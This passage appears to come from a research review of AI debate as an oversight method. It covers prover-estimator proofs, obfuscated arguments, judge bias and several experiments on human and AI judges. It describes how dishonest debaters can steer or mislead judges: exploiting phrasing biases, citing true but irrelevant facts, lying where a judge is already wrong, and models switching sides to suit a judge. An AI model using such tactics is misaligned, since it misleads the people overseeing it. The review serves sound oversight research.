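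A false answer loses with a probability of at least 1 in *ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5 rounds, that is at least 1 in 1,024, even though an argument with 99 sub-claims at every split would have about 9.5 billion leaves. Running the debate about 3,070 times would catch a false answer with at least 95 percent probability.

This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, however, a good strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that Alice commits to a strategy first, and recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

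The newer protocol assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about a leaf. If the judge wrongly rejected one true leaf in 1,000, and a single loss were enough to reject Alice's answer, an honest Alice would win all 3,070 debates only about 5 percent of the time. Repeating the debate to catch false answers would therefore also reject most true ones.

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doesn't help with obfuscation, because its all-powerful debaters could simply find the flaw.

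### What Barnes thought was still unsolved

Barnes praised the proofs in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think they should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. She found the paper's title slightly misleading. She saw obfuscation as a completeness problem, so she hadn't been looking for a guarantee that false answers lose. She noted that in her original post she had never denied that a judge could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

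She also thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in that post. This is plausible because the honest physics arguments have many steps, and Bob could exploit the small doubts about those steps as he does with the 100-step chain.

Barnes wanted a protocol that could distinguish cases where the debaters would quickly know which branch contained a flaw, if there were one, from cases where they wouldn't. The short proof behind the primality test is an example of the first kind, and the intervals that might contain a factor of RSA-2048 are an example of the second. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make this distinction directly. If an honest proof has 100 necessary steps, Bob can express a small false doubt about each one, even if he would have spotted a real error at once.

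Barnes saw some hope that the problem is rarer in practice than in theory. The honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used poor tactics and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she also mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which an AI system learns to translate a language but may have no short, stable argument that its translation is right.

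Irving agreed with her assessment. According to the post, the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. He told another commenter that stability isn't enough, because an argument must also be compact and Alice must know the answers to her sub-claims. Without that last condition, one could use algebra to turn any question into a huge set of related ones, with plenty of independent evidence that no debater could work out.

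Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, suggested questions that might show how often stable arguments exist. In his example, the debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and the judge, who can't see it, has to decide whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can describe a different but valid proof. The honest debater has to argue from what would be natural or clear in a textbook, and Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence.

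Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Irving said that the studies since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation, and that his team at the UK AI Security Institute planned more experiments with people and more datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and a standard of very high reliability. She argued that a study that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

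### A judge with a predictable bias

The proofs assume that the judge gets the last claim right. In another comment, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. He thought Alice would win, because she writes the sub-claims and chooses which one the judge sees.

Suppose the judge accepts "The pump is working" but rejects "The pump has not failed", which means the same thing. Bob gives "The pump is working" a 100 percent chance. Alice says this is too high and offers "The pump has not failed" as her only sub-claim. The judge contradicts Bob if he gives the sub-claim 100 percent too, and he contradicts himself if he gives it 0 percent to match the judge. If Bob had started at 0 percent, Alice would have said this was too low and used "The pump is working" as her sub-claim.

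Bob can limit the damage by starting at 50 percent and contradicting himself at the first split, where the stakes are lowest. Alice still collects half of those stakes, which with *r* = 1/4 is twice what an honest answer earns from the opening draw. She can do this whether her original answer was true or false, so the judge's bias restores the steering that the protocol was designed to remove.

Irving replied by imagining a judge who checks every branch of the argument instead of just one. If biased answers would lead even that judge to a wrong conclusion, the problem arises before the debate rules apply. He thought some protocols might still resist some kinds of systematic error, but he called the problem a big one. His example was AI systems doing safety research under human supervision, since people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

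### Training small models with these rules

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and later runs used the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the judge and decided each final claim by majority vote over several checks.

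Training ran for up to 100 rounds with the smallest model. The estimator learned after every round to reduce the squared error of its probabilities. The prover learned by reinforcement learning after every fifth round. It was rewarded for finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and for producing arguments that led to correct answers. The estimator was trained only to be accurate, so this isn't quite the zero-sum game in the proofs.

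Neither the prover nor the estimator improved much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its squared error kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with occasional positive spikes. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed its behaviour. With the two larger models, the estimator's error still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward hovered near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

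In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's sub-claims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave every sub-claim a probability near 50 percent, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, but their measurements support only the second explanation. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have moved away from its starting point and earned more over time. The failure therefore looks like a different kind of erasure from the one in the proofs. In the proofs, a liar earns nothing because a skilled estimator leaves it nothing to exploit, whereas here the prover earned nothing because it was too weak to exploit a poor estimator.

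Under the original rules, a stronger prover could easily have exploited an estimator that gives every sub-claim 50 percent. It could pick any sub-claim it knew to be true or false, say whether the estimate was too low or too high, and gain half the final stakes, whichever answer it had defended. Improving the prover without also improving the estimator could therefore leave the judge misled rather than only uninformed.

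Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but the limitations they list make that hard to establish. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the rewards were only weakly related to whether an answer was correct. They also did not test deliberately hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They recommend checking the judge's reliability first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and testing hidden flaws only once learning is stable.

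## Reading-comprehension debates with unequal debaters

Guan and Hou trained their small models on questions from QuALITY and gave the estimator the passage. Four earlier studies also used QuALITY questions but hid the passage from the judge, who had to rely on what the debaters said and quoted. Debate helped these judges do much better than guessing, as long as the two debaters were equally skilled. There is much less evidence about debates in which the dishonest debater is more skilled, although judges seem most likely to be misled in those debates.

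### A judge who hasn't read the story

The passages are mostly science-fiction stories and average about 28,000 characters. One debater defends the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other defends a tempting wrong answer. Either can quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match the text exactly, so the judge can tell which ones are genuine. Hiding the story from the judge imitates the gap between a capable AI system and its supervisor, even when the judge is as clever as the debaters.

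All four studies date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now several generations old. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people for most of its debates. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

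In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. They made the debaters more persuasive without training them. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge.

The other two studies did train their debaters. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) rewarded versions of Claude 2 for convincing a judge, and trained the judge at the same time to recognise correct answers. Each debater made a single speech without seeing its opponent's. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate copies of itself and learn from the results.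 Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained to imitate human judges.

The table gives the judge's accuracy in each study. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
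| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Claude 2, before training | 73.1% | – | 67.2% |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Claude 2, halfway | 74.7% | – | 66.0% |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Claude 2, after training | 77.7% | – | 67.0% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | 77% | 68% | – |

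The studies set their baselines differently. Michael and colleagues had no separate blind condition, but their judges began with a probability between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates. Khan and colleagues measured their human baseline of 60 percent on a different set of questions from the debates. Radhakrishnan's blind judge scored a surprisingly high 67 percent, perhaps because the wording of the answers contained clues to which was correct. As in the 100-question test, Radhakrishnan's averages don't show how many correct beliefs the debates overturned.

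### Unsure and wrong, or confident and wrong

A judge who starts near 50 percent has hardly any prior belief for a debate to overturn, so the judge's final confidence is more informative than the accuracy. An uninformed judge should finish near 50 percent, while a misled judge finishes confident in the wrong answer.

In the debates that human judges read without asking questions, Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75 percent confident in 65 percent of cases, and were right in 94 percent of those. Overall accuracy was about 88 percent. So about 12 verdicts in every 100 were wrong, of which about four came from confident judges and eight from judges who were less sure, and who were closer to being uninformed than misled.

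Michael and colleagues' judges made more confident mistakes. When they were at least 95 percent sure after a debate between people, they were right only 88 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Ignoring that penalty, a judge who is 95 percent sure scores 0.93 bits more than one who says 50 percent if right, and 3.3 bits less if wrong. A judge who is always 95 percent sure therefore has to be right 78 percent of the time to match one who always says 50 percent.

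Human consultancies gave the judges an average of only 0.01 bits of information per round, compared with 0.09 for human debates. Judges in the consultancies picked the right answer 74 percent of the time, but their confident mistakes cancelled almost all the benefit.

Most of the mistakes in debates seem to have come from weak play by the honest debater. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In Khan and colleagues' debates the figure for poor use of evidence was 67 percent. Judges also missed clear arguments or stopped after one round. Only 4 percent of the wrong verdicts in the first study and 9 percent in the second involved a debate that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow. (A verdict could have several causes.)

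### When both debaters improve

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because the consultant was just as free to use its skill to argue for the wrong answer. Similarly, Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts, while training consultants made no clear difference. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy when both debaters were equally skilled.

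To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the formula gives the first player a probability of winning of

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent therefore wins 76 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins 91 percent. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. When GPT-4-Turbo debated a copy of itself, the judge was right 76 percent of the time, so defending the correct answer gave a debater an advantage of about 200 points. This advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

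It isn't clear how much of that advantage comes from the truth being easier to defend. Developers had trained these models to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues found that they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. Choosing the most tempting wrong answer reduced the problem. Michael and colleagues saw something similar in consultancies with GPT-4. Human judges were right 87 percent of the time when the adviser was dishonest and only 74 percent when it was honest, because the model lied so badly that judges could tell. A debater without these weaknesses would presumably win more often with false answers.

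Refutation doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two speeches for each answer, written by advisers who never saw each other's arguments. The judge's accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 77 percent for real debates, and debates with one turn were just as accurate as those with two. Training did change how much the debaters quoted. The fully trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the untrained ones. The honest side probably won mainly because the story contained better quotations for it. This is worrying because the honest debater has to beat an obfuscated argument by finding a flaw in it, and the reading-comprehension debates give little evidence that finding flaws affected the verdict.

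### When the dishonest debater is better

Radhakrishnan's study directly examined debates between unequal opponents. Judge accuracy was "quite seriously impacted" by the difference in Elo rating between the honest and dishonest debaters, though the fully trained judge was affected notably less than the others. The update plots the decline but gives no figures for it, and doesn't report how large the rating difference had to be before the judge did worse than the blind baseline.

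With equal debaters, the final judge was right 77.7 percent of the time, which under the Elo formula corresponds to a 217-point advantage for arguing the true answer. The blind baseline of 67.0 percent corresponds to 123 points. As a rough estimate, the dishonest debater would need a lead of about 94 points to cancel everything the judge had gained from the debates.

| Judge | Value of defending the truth | Lead that brings accuracy down to the blind baseline | Stronger debater's win rate if the two swap sides |
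|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 174 points | 49 points | 56% |
| Halfway | 188 points | 73 points | 58% |
| After training | 217 points | 94 points | 59% |

These leads are small. The last column shows how often the stronger debater would win if each debater defended the truth half the time, and 59 percent is not much better than even. By this estimate, training nearly doubled the lead the judge could withstand, which fits Radhakrishnan's finding that the trained judge coped better. But the estimate assumes that extra skill adds the same number of points on every question, which is unlikely when the judge already has a strong view on some of them.

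A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a good enough debater can steer the judge. Under the formula, a dishonest debater with a 400-point lead would reduce the final judge's accuracy to 26 percent, and with a larger lead accuracy would approach zero. If the dishonest debater could only confuse the judge, the judge would fall back on the prior, and accuracy would level off near 67 percent however large the lead became. If the judge became so confused that the verdict was random, accuracy would be 50 percent.

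If the judge's measured accuracy levelled off at the blind baseline, that would suggest the debates only left the judge uninformed, while a fall far below 50 percent would be strong evidence that they misled the judge. Accuracy between 50 and 67 percent could come from either. Radhakrishnan's reported numbers are not enough to tell which happened.

The other studies don't settle the question either. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths, but to save time they paired debaters of similar rank, so very unequal matches would have been uncommon. They rated the strongest version of GPT-4-Turbo about 200 points above a version of GPT-3.5. If GPT-4-Turbo defended the wrong answer against GPT-3.5, the rating formula predicts that the judge would be right about half the time, close to the blind baseline of 48 percent. Accuracy might be a little lower, since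 weaker debaters gained less from defending the truth. So even this large gap might not lower the judge's accuracy clearly below the baseline.

Arnesen and colleagues report that the fully trained debater beat its untrained starting version 82.5 percent of the time. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the winner was the debater that received more than 50 percent of the judge's confidence on average. A trained debater that received 80 percent when it was honest and 30 percent when it was dishonest would win with an average of 55 percent, even though the judge favoured the correct answer both times. The 82.5 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often greater skill made a false answer win.

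*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a later and broader study, points out that earlier work had tested only a few models. It examines how debate results depend on the strength of the debaters and of the judge. The gap in strength between the debaters and the judge also matters, but it is different from the gap between the two debaters.

### Two copies of a model can still be unequal

Even when a model debates a copy of itself, the two debaters may differ in how well they can argue for their assigned answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that models argue more persuasively for positions that agree with their own beliefs. It points out that a debater assigned the correct answer may not believe it. If its opponent believes the wrong answer, the opponent may be more convincing.

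Arnesen and colleagues' data allow a rough check. Before the self-play training, they asked their debater which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose the correct one on 66 percent of questions. Judges of the later debates were right 82.5 percent of the time on those questions and 65.7 percent of the time on the questions where the model had preferred the wrong answer. Defending the correct answer gave an advantage of about 270 Elo points on the first group and 110 on the second.

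Some of that difference must be because the second group of questions was harder for everyone. But even when the model leaned towards the wrong answer, the debater defending the right one usually won. Any advantage the dishonest debater gained from arguing for what the model believed was too small to outweigh the honest debater's better quotations.

Speech length can also make debaters unequal. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, debaters who wrote 300 words received higher ratings than those who wrote 100, because the AI judge preferred long arguments. The researchers imposed strict word limits to prevent this. Without limits, a dishonest debater would gain an advantage just by writing more.

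### An adviser with no opponent

The most unequal contest is consultancy, where average accuracy can hide how completely the adviser controls the verdict.

Khan and colleagues' AI judge was right 54 percent of the time in consultancies, slightly better than the blind baseline of 48 percent. Its accuracy was near 50 percent because it almost always followed its adviser and only half the advisers were honest, not because the advisers told it almost nothing. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90 percent of the time. If it agreed exactly 90 percent of the time, its overall accuracy of 54 percent means it was right 94 percent of the time with honest advisers and 14 percent with dishonest ones.

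That is steering, but it came from the judge's tendency to agree and didn't require a clever argument. Arnesen and colleagues largely removed this tendency by training their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human judgments. Before the training, it agreed with advisers 72 percent of the time. Afterwards, it agreed with even the most persuasive adviser only about half the time. It was 68 percent accurate across all consultancies, which suggests that it was right about two thirds of the time whether the adviser was honest or dishonest.

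Michael and colleagues' human judges fell between these extremes. A dishonest human adviser, arguing unopposed, deceived them 40 percent of the time. The judges could ask questions and knew that the adviser had an even chance of being dishonest. A judge who sees a strong case and a weak reply in a debate may be less suspicious, so consultancy isn't necessarily the worst case.

### When a few checks make the judge worse

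If unequal debaters can mislead a judge, letting the judge check some facts might help. A small 2026 experiment tested this with debates about three invented continents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a one-page description of each continent and 106 questions in total, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the descriptions, debated each question three times, for 318 debates of three rounds each.

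The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but after the debate it could ask an oracle whether the text supported particular claims. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
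|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | – |

Both judges did worse when they could ask one, two or five questions than when they could ask none. The larger judge's errors rose from about six in 318 debates with no questions to 30 with two. Some of the changes in the smaller judge's error rate could be due to chance, particularly the rise from 18.6 to 21.4 percent. The lack of errors in the 39 debates with 20 questions could also be due to chance, since there would be about a 12 percent chance of seeing none if the true error rate were still 5.3 percent.

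The experimenter read the debates that the judge got right without the oracle but wrong with it, and found two main causes. One was that the oracle rejected a true or nearly true claim that the judge had picked from the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid but didn't mention any dispute, and the oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed". Such mistakes accounted for about 60 percent of the larger judge's new errors.

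In other cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the claim, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. These cases accounted for about 80 percent of the smaller judge's new errors.

Only the second cause looks useful to a debater trying to influence the verdict. A mistaken "no" from the oracle can damage either side. It mostly hurt the honest side here because that side was winning 98 percent of debates with the larger judge, so there were almost no false verdicts to correct. But a dishonest debater can deliberately fill its speeches with true but irrelevant facts, whichever answer it has to defend. The debaters in this experiment weren't trained in that tactic, so the results don't show how effective it could be.

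The experiment also has no blind baseline. The larger judge was right 98 percent of the time despite knowing nothing about the invented continents, which may mean that the debates were very informative or that the correct answers sounded more precise. In the experimenter's example, the correct answer includes a specific percentage and the wrong one contains no figures.

### Lies that a quotation can refute

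Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They point out that Barnes and Christiano had chosen tricky questions to look for the limits of debate, and that the judge in the physics debates had no verified evidence to rely on. In their own debates, the debaters could quote the story and the judges could ask questions.

The quotations probably matter most. Both debaters have the whole story, so a flaw is hard to hide. If a dishonest debater says the captain never left the ship, the honest one can look for the passage where he does. The debaters are more like engineers who can run the payroll function to find the failing line than engineers who can only read the code and suspect a bug. The debates are also too short for an argument with a thousand steps. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and their human debates revealed only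 3.5 percent of the story.

Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when debaters could only quote. They warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. This would mislead the judge, but it wouldn't be obfuscation, because the honest debater would know exactly which parts were invented.

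A few of the questions come closer to the problem of obfuscated debates. In 26 percent of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14 percent it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. An honest debater might be sure why a character acted as he did but unable to point to a sentence that proves it. The studies don't report the judges' confidence separately for these cases, so we can't tell whether the judges were uninformed or misled.

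The success of these debates therefore doesn't show that judges can cope with hidden flaws. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, and Arnesen and colleagues don't rule out that stronger models will learn to confuse the judge with long arguments.

Newer experiments use tasks without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues' experiments used debates on scientific topics, but the speeches were too short for obfuscation. Code is a more promising test because a program can contain a bug that nobody can find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used code and logic problems in which one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just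 summarising them.

In two pairings of models, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate made no difference to accuracy. Such a critic is much like the engineer who can't find the bug. The lack of any average effect is consistent with erasure but doesn't establish it. The rate at which these judges checked claims for themselves also fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. This is worrying because a judge who treats a critic's objection as testimony is easier to mislead than one who verifies it.

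Debates about mathematics are another test, because a derivation can hide a mistake. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where RLAIF means training a model on another model's feedback, debaters found it considerably harder to learn to persuade a judge of the true solution after an opponent had given a flawed derivation than to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Two copies of the same model could therefore become unequal through training, because the honest one has the harder skill to learn.

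## Judges who already hold a view

The judges in the reading-comprehension debates had never seen the stories, so they had few beliefs for a debater to exploit, but people who supervise AI systems will often have an opinion before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recorded judges' opinions before and after debates about COVID-19, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* let models choose a side after reading a description of their judge.

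### Sorting the judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge received up to 15 claims related to the survey's topics, for example that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19, or that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

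The judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, the judge gave a second verdict and confidence. GPT-4o played every debater and adviser. In consultancy, it defended a side chosen at random. It could cite a supplied collection of reliable and unreliable web pages, which the judge couldn't read. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

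All 68 judges took part in consultancies, but the researchers then invited only 51 of them back for debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were hardly more accurate at the start than the full group, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, which would make debate look better than it is.

### What the gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points measure

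The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, where the overall difference is 10.1 points. They can't be gains from before the debate to after it, because average accuracy rose by only 6.9 points over the debate, and two groups of similar size that gained 15.2 and 4.7 points would have averaged about 10.

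After consultancy, a mainstream judge's odds of being right were 0.70 times a sceptic's, and after debate they were 1.10 times a sceptic's. Combining these odds ratios from the paper with the overall averages gives the following estimates of each group's final accuracy.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Right after consultancy | about 56% | about 64% |
| Right after debate | about 71% | about 69% |
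| Difference | 15.2 points | 4.7 points |

With a little over 200 sessions in each cell, chance could easily produce a difference of 4.7 points. The difference for mainstream judges is too large for chance to produce easily. However, the study doesn't establish that debate helped one group more than the other, because the test comparing debate's effect in the two groups gave *p* = .13.

The final version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, keeps the COVID-19 figures and also reports results for human judges on climate claims. An earlier text describes the climate tests as using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percent across the two topics. The 10 percent figure comes from COVID-19, so the advantage on climate was presumably closer to 4 percent.

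### Which way the judges moved

The judges' confidence helps show how consultancy affected them. The researchers computed Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The last column of the table roughly converts each score into the confidence a judge would have had to state every time to get that score at the same accuracy.

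| | Accuracy | Brier score | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 78% |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 91% |
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 83% |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 85% |

Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged but made the judges much more confident in their verdicts. If it had only left them uninformed, their confidence would also have stayed the same. Debate raised accuracy but hardly changed confidence. Even so, the judges' final score was only slightly better than if they had said 50 percent every time.

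Among mainstream judges, 22.9 percent of judgments went from right to wrong in consultancy and 8.6 percent did in debate. These judges ended at 56 percent accuracy after consultancy and 71 percent after debate. If they began at the average accuracy for each kind of session, about 17 in every 100 judgments must have gone from wrong to right in consultancy and about 16 in debate. On that assumption, debate was no better than a lone adviser at correcting mistakes, and its advantage came from overturning fewer correct beliefs.

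Consultancy looks worse still once honest and dishonest advisers are separated. Only half the advisers argued for the wrong answer, so only about 31 of the 63 correct beliefs in every 100 faced a dishonest adviser. Assuming that honest advisers didn't talk anyone out of the truth, the judges abandoned 23 of those 31. Dishonest advisers with no opponent thus overturned roughly three quarters of the correct beliefs they argued against, which is close to steering. In a debate, a dishonest debater argued against all 63 correct beliefs, and the judges gave up about nine, or 14 percent. They also gave up about 45 percent of their wrong beliefs. On balance, then, debate moved mainstream judges towards the truth, rather than leaving them at their priors or leading them to follow the dishonest debater.

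There is less evidence about sceptics. If they too started with average accuracy, debate raised it by about six points and consultancy by about three. The abstract describes them as judges "who initially misjudge claims", which suggests that they started lower and gained more. Either way, debate doesn't seem to have made them less accurate on average, though they could have abandoned many correct beliefs even as their average accuracy rose.

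The labels are also a weaker guide to a judge's prior than they seem. Someone can be certain that the virus came from a laboratory and have no opinion about antibody levels in men. Some of the errors that debate corrected were probably guesses, which are easier to shift than convictions.

### AI judges with borrowed opinions

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced each human judge with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a person with that judge's age, politics, religion and answers about COVID-19. The debaters saw this description in only one of the two conditions.

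| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters could see | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters couldn't see | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| Human judges | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Giving the debaters a description of the judge did no harm in this experiment. But the experimenters had assigned the sides, so the honest debater could use the description as well as the dishonest one, and neither could switch to an answer the judge would prefer.

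These judges also may not have held the beliefs they were given. With personas, they agreed with the corresponding human's verdict after a debate 66.1 percent of the time. Two judges this accurate would agree about 61 percent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Without personas, GPT-4o agreed with the humans slightly more often (67.9 percent). The personas improved the AI judge's accuracy without making it repeat the person's mistakes, so this experiment is weak evidence about judges who are actually attached to a false belief.

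### Choosing a side to suit the judge

The experiment in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* let the debaters choose which side to argue. Its questions were matters of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions, five times each and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated a model's usual answer as its belief. They call this a relatively weak measure of belief.

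The researchers then asked a model which side it wanted to defend, and described a judge who would disagree with its usual answer. For instance, if the model usually put duty ahead of revenge, they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models frequently abandoned their usual answer for the one this judge would prefer. They rarely did so without the description, and the difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (*p* < 0.0001). The two GPT models switched more often in debate, where they would face an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they would argue alone.

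Switching shows that these models, without any training for debate, will use information about a judge's prior to decide what to argue. It doesn't imply that a model had changed its view of the question, because the models were instructed to convince the judge and switching was a sensible way to do that.

### The judge who never saw the description

It is unclear whether switching helped them win, because the vindictive judge didn't exist. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided every debate, with no persona and with instructions to stay objective.

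Haiku nevertheless seems to have had strong preferences. In simultaneous debates, where each debater writes its speech before seeing the other's for that round, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models on each side. On average, 84.5 percent of those verdicts favoured the same answer. Coin tosses would have produced about 58 percent, because one side usually gets a few more by luck. Based on the debaters' Elo ratings, GPT-o3, the strongest, would win about 76 percent of debates against Gemini, the weakest. Arguing for Haiku's preferred answer therefore helped a debater more than being the strongest model against the weakest.

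The researchers suspect that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role. One answer may also have had better arguments, since some of the dilemmas have an obvious answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. The researchers suggest that future work measure the judge's beliefs beforehand, which would help separate the two explanations.

Haiku's preferences also complicate the paper's other findings. In sequential debates, where the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, each with 290 debates. The natural explanation is that nobody can answer the last speech, an advantage that a debater trained to speak last might exploit much further. However, the second speaker may also have won because it was often defending the answer Haiku already preferred. The debater who chose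 a side also spoke first, and had often moved to the imaginary judge's side, which left the second speaker with the answer that the first speaker usually gave. If Haiku's views resembled those of the other language models, Haiku often preferred that answer too. Having both models take a turn at opening doesn't fix this, because when both picked the same answer, that answer went first both times.

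But other evidence suggests that speaking order matters. In the COVID-19 study's tests of AI judges, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

A similar doubt applies to the finding that all four models earned higher ratings when they argued for their own beliefs. If Haiku shared those beliefs, the models may have won because they had the easier side to defend, not because conviction made them more persuasive. In a follow-up, the researchers showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's usual answer and one against it. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the usual answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that models argue more elaborately against their beliefs because doing so takes more effort. The result is also what one would expect if Haiku's verdicts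 depended more on which side a model argued than on how well it argued.

### The answer that needs the least persuasion

In feature debates, the judge's prior gives one side an advantage. A debater who knows the prior can gain this advantage by picking the answer the judge already leans towards.

The estimates for mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study suggest how large this advantage could be. The dishonest debater won about 14 percent of the time when the judge started with the right answer and about 55 percent when the judge started with the wrong one. Those debaters couldn't choose their side and didn't know what the judge thought. A debater who knew the judge's view and could choose a side would lie mainly where the judge was already mistaken.

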